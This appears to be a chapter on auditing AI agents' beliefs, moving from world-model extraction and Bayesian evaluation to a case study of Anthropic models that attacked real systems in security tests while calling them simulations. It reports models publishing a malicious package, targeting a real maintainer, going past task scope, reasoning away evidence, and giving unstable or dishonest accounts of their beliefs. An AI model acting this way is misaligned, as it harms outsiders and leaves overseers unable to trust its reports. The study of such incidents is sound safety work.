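An auditor without access to activations may still be able to recover an agent's world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at enough goals must contain a model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because here the observer sets the goals.

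Suppose a robot has a lever that lights a lamp 80% of the time. Before it starts, an auditor has it commit to one of two goals, getting the lamp to light at most 70 times in 100 presses or more than 70 times. A competent robot picks the second. The auditor then raises the threshold until the robot switches, which should happen near 80. The switching point reveals the probability that the robot's choices rely on.

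In general, let P be the true chance that an action has a given result and P̂ the estimate that the observer extracts. The agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its success rate on each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 6 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and 2 points for goals of 1,001 steps. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices may reveal nothing about its world model, because it can choose the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, the method also worked for agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average.

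The proof assumes that the agent is competent, so the joint hypothesis problem returns. An agent that does badly may have a wrong picture of its environment, or a good picture and poor planning, and the theorem can't be used to tell which. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what such an agent knows. They also offer a version that recovers the agent's own world model, accurate or not, if the agent acts almost as well as possible according to that model. But this version will attribute a belief of 65% to a robot that believes 80% and plans as though the figure were 65%. Methods that recover priors from behaviour by assuming correct updating have the same weakness.

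The original theorem also covers only environments the agent can observe completely, which leaves out the hidden facts that evidence is usually about. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part of their environment.

### Behaviour or mechanism?

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, applies Bayes' rule to the choice between behavioural and internal evidence. An evaluator assigns a prior to each hypothesis about how a system solves a task, then estimates how likely the observed performance is under each. The evaluator must also average over *auxiliary factors*, which affect performance but aren't part of the ability in question. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, had warned that overlooking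 such factors can make a competent model look incompetent.

One argument for looking inside the model is that behaviour is weaker evidence of how a language model solves a task than of how a person does. Decades of research have narrowed down how people are likely to solve a task, and psychologists understand the effects of attention, motivation and memory. For language models, evaluators have only weak priors about the strategies that training produces, and they understand little about the effects of prompt formatting or how a model splits text into tokens. This leaves many hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, and examining the internal computation can separate them.

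Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone who can't reason about probabilities fails a test 80% of the time, and someone who can reason about them fails 5% of the time, through inattention. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises an evaluator's confidence that the ability is missing from 50% to 94%. If odd formatting makes a capable language model fail 40% of the time, and a model without the ability still fails 80% of the time, the ratio is only 2 and the evaluator's confidence rises to 67%.

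Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take nearly the opposite view. They think current methods for matching internal features to everyday concepts such as belief are too fragile, and want researchers to ground them in severe tests of behaviour across realistic settings.

The ICML paper's own framework partly supports this objection. A successful probe is strong evidence only if it would probably have failed on a model that doesn't hold the belief, and Jerpelea's second network scored 0.41 without having learned the ring. Interventions provide better evidence, but researchers still judge them by the model's behaviour. Richens and colleagues add that such tests risk circularity, because expecting a model to respond sensibly to a changed belief comes close to assuming that it already has a world model. Internal evidence is most useful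 when behaviour has already narrowed the explanations to a few that predict different activations.

Many auditors will rely instead on the reasoning a model writes out before answering. They must then also assume that the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. When Dalal and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step about the swapping codes, it gave the right number only 9% of the time. Without written reasoning, its next-token probability for the right number was 98.7% where the evidence was strongest. In the written reasoning, GPT-4o took the prompt literally and guessed among the unused numbers, as a Bayesian would if they thought swapping codes were extremely rare. The next-token probabilities fit a much higher prior for swaps, so the world model an auditor attributed to GPT-4o would depend on which record they trusted.

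## A worked diagnosis: models that took real systems for simulations

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to work out what several of its models had believed when they broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had mostly described these systems as part of the exercise. An auditor could attribute the break-ins to the models' prior, signal model, updating or goals, and much of the evidence for each explanation comes from the models' own written reasoning. Anthropic published its fullest account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September.

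### What the models were told, saw and concluded

Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to find secret text on a fictional company's machine. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the model access. The prompt also set no limits on where to search.

Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on a public software registry. When the registry's sign-up page tried to block bots, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the registry were real, then concluded that the registry was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model's reasons were that it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the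 site's security certificates, which were genuine, and that the systems' clocks showed 2026. When outside companies' security scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

An internal research model took the question more seriously and used about 50,000 tokens to test whether its surroundings were real. It found genuine certificates, but some replies seemed to arrive too fast, and it concluded it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. Much later, it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

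When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether its target was real, it said yes in 89% of answers. In 75%, it also said that it had permission, usually guessing that the organisers had an arrangement with the company. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system from 69% to 23%. An auditor who tested only whether the model believed the company was real would have missed the important error, its belief that it had permission.

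### Four diagnoses of Mythos 5

Mythos 5 had good reason to start with a high prior on "simulation". Its instructions described its environment as a simulation, and many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations. In about 0.025% of its episodes of reinforcement learning (training by reward), Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by noting, correctly, that a website or application was fake. Anthropic suggests that training in simulations may lead its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

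The model may also have expected simulations to look real. Anthropic noted in July that security tests commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one. Or the model may have given the evidence too little weight. It may also have valued finding the flag so much more than avoiding harm to outsiders that it would have acted the same way whether or not it believed the target was real.

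| Diagnosis | What would single it out | Is it in the September report? |
|---|---|---|
| High prior on "simulation" | It accepts that the signs favour reality, and changes its mind once there are enough | No, its recognition of real-world harm fell as signs accumulated |
| Expects simulations to look real | It thinks each sign about as likely in a simulation as in reality | No, the tests didn't ask for these probabilities |
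| Underweights evidence | It responds too little even by its own prior and likelihoods | Only indirectly, through answers that varied with irrelevant details |
| Goal made the answer irrelevant | Its belief changes but its actions don't | Partly, since hints didn't stop it but a plain statement did |

### From 99% to 50%

Suppose Mythos 5 began 99% sure that it was in a simulation. The odds are 99 to 1, so to bring its belief down to 50%, the evidence has to be 99 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation:

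$$\frac{99}{1}\times\frac{1}{99}=1$$

A run lasting many hours should turn up at least five independent signs that the system is real. If each is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, five give a likelihood ratio of 243 and lower the belief in a simulation from 99% to 29%. A model that gave each sign only 39% of its proper weight would need eleven to get below 50%. A model that updated perfectly but started out 99.9992% sure would also need eleven, so counting the signs doesn't distinguish an extreme prior from weak updating.

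The signs also have to be independent, and a good enough simulation would produce all of them at once. Let f be the share of simulations that look exactly like the real internet. However much realistic evidence arrives, the odds can't fall below

$$99\times f$$

If one simulation in ten is a perfect imitation, the model's belief that it is in a simulation never falls below 91%. It can fall to 50% only if at most one simulation in 99 is perfect. Nobody can copy the whole internet, but a language model can invent plausible replies to whatever another model does, and Anthropic used Claude this way in its follow-up experiments. Keeping the replies convincing for a whole run would be harder, though a model partway through a run might not know that.

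A careful agent would also stop well before its belief that the target is simulated fell to 50%. At a 5% chance that the target is real, continuing makes sense only if the harm to a real target is less than 19 times the benefit of progress in a simulated one.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident, without the surrounding transcript, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest. For the internal research model's tests of its surroundings, the figures were 66% judged real without the transcript and 31% clearly treated as real during the incident.

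Anthropic took these gaps as signs of bias, but different priors could also produce them. Suppose a result is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. A copy that starts out 50% sure the system is real will become 75% sure, while one that starts out 99% sure it is a simulation will still be 97% sure, and both will have updated correctly. A better test would give the copies the original instructions and ask how likely each result would be in a simulation and in reality.

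The change in the model's answers over time is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This dropped to about 15% by action 250 and later to nearly zero, although the model had seen much more of the real internet by then. A high prior on being in a simulation can't explain this fall. An expectation that simulations look real can't explain it either, because evidence that is equally likely in both cases shouldn't change the belief. The fall would make sense only if the model thought some of what it saw was more likely in a simulation, as it did with the 2026 clocks.

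The model's answers also varied with things that had no bearing on the truth. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. When it conceded a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time, though the question gave it no new information about the internet. In one exchange it cut its estimate from 5% to 1–2%, calling the first figure a lazy hedge. These results suggest that its reports were dishonest or unstable, but they don't show how much weight it gave to evidence.

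The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a software project. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a false statement that it was offline can't have caused the mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 kinds of argument that the investigators considered clearly invalid. In one, models inferred that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the investigators gave it a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it had no value as evidence. All the invalid arguments they found favoured a simulation, whereas careless mistakes should have gone both ways.

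Even here, the verdict depends on a signal model. One answer that Järviniemi and colleagues quote includes the claim that real developers rarely advertise their AI tools, while designers of exercises plant such clues. If that were true, the file would be evidence of an exercise. The claim is doubtful now that so many programmers use AI, but an auditor could check it by counting such files in public projects. If it is false, this error is in the model's beliefs about developers.

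### Did the answer matter?

Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, adding evidence that the outside systems were real. The share of reruns in which it said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted against them in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence. Its goal seems to have made the question of whether the systems were real irrelevant to its decision.

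However, a model can say that something might be real while giving it only a 5% chance. In a related experiment, Anthropic asked directly whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The share of answers acknowledging this was 17% with the added evidence and 10% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence may have changed the model's wording more than its belief.

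When one line of output plainly showed that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. So its choices did depend on whether the host was real, once that was beyond doubt. A model that is nearly certain it is in a simulation would behave this way, but so would a less certain model that gives little weight to outsiders' interests, because beliefs and goals can have the same effect on choices.

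The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the last thing it had read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Neither a stable belief nor a stable goal explains this difference well. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity leads it to continue despite the instruction.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a wider gap between what a model said and what it did. Mythos 5 resumed its task from a summary of earlier work, which they edited to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once they had added about four, the model, when asked, said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every rerun, even with all 16. When they also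 added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

If those answers express the belief that Mythos 5 acted on, a high prior on "simulation" can't explain its behaviour. It might instead have held one belief when questioned and another while working, much as models give inconsistent probabilities in separate chats. These reruns were also simulated, so a model that noticed this would have been right to doubt the summary.

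### Anthropic's judgement and its critics

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and said the models had come to their false belief "arguably reasonably". A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September report kept both, calling them biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

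Tools for reading the model's activations gave only weak support. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language produced signs that the surroundings were real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considered the result inconclusive by itself.

A training experiment may be more informative. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that teach appropriate limits, such as tasks that reward a model for giving up when it can't legitimately finish. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Training on when to stop seems to have improved how the model treated evidence, which we would expect if pressure to finish had been distorting its reasoning. But the investigation found no single root cause.

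The case for bias is weaker for the internal research model, which had at least run tests and found mixed evidence. When questioned, it admitted to some bias in every answer, but the questioner had already told it that it was explaining away signs of reality. A model inclined to agree with its questioner might have said the same whether or not it was biased.

Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how far to trust a model's account of its own reasoning. Outside the company, McKerchar responded to the July disclosure in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, treating the events as a containment failure, in line with long-standing security principles. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, agreed to carry out its own investigation.

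AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues think Claude Opus 5.5 may have improved partly because it more often suspects that its alignment is being tested.

Simulated tests can't easily settle this, because a model that believes it is in a simulation is correct. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The newer models did this only after saying their surroundings were fake. A model that is good at spotting simulations and one that assumes everything is a simulation would look the same in such a test.

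### The model that thought it was 2024

A milder case from November 2025 is easier to diagnose. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it kept denying that the year was 2025. It accused him of tricking it with fake images and engineered search results, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*. Its training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Once it could access live information, it accepted the date and apologised, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

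This looks like a high prior combined with distrust of the user. Gemini 3 dismissed the search results that Karpathy showed it but believed those it could look up itself, like the distrustful model in the 20%-to-30% example, which doubts one source but believes a reliable instrument. A general tendency to underweight evidence should have slowed its response to both. It also had no obvious goal that depended on the year being 2024. But this is only one conversation, and the live results may have been better evidence.

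Distrusting Karpathy was reasonable, since users can fake screenshots, but the model's prior about the date was not. Developers release a model after its training data end, so all its conversations with the public take place after the events in those data. A model that accounted for this would have assigned 2025 a fairly high probability before Karpathy offered any proof.

Mythos 5 seems to have made a similar mistake when it took the 2026 clocks as proof of staging. If it believed the year was still 2025, the inference was sensible, because real computers rarely get the year wrong. Anthropic nevertheless lists an argument of this kind among its examples of severe biased reasoning. An auditor could distinguish a false belief from biased reasoning by rerunning the exercise with convincing evidence of the date at the start. The model should then take the other signs of reality more seriously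 if an outdated prior was the problem, but it will probably find another excuse to continue if it was looking for one.
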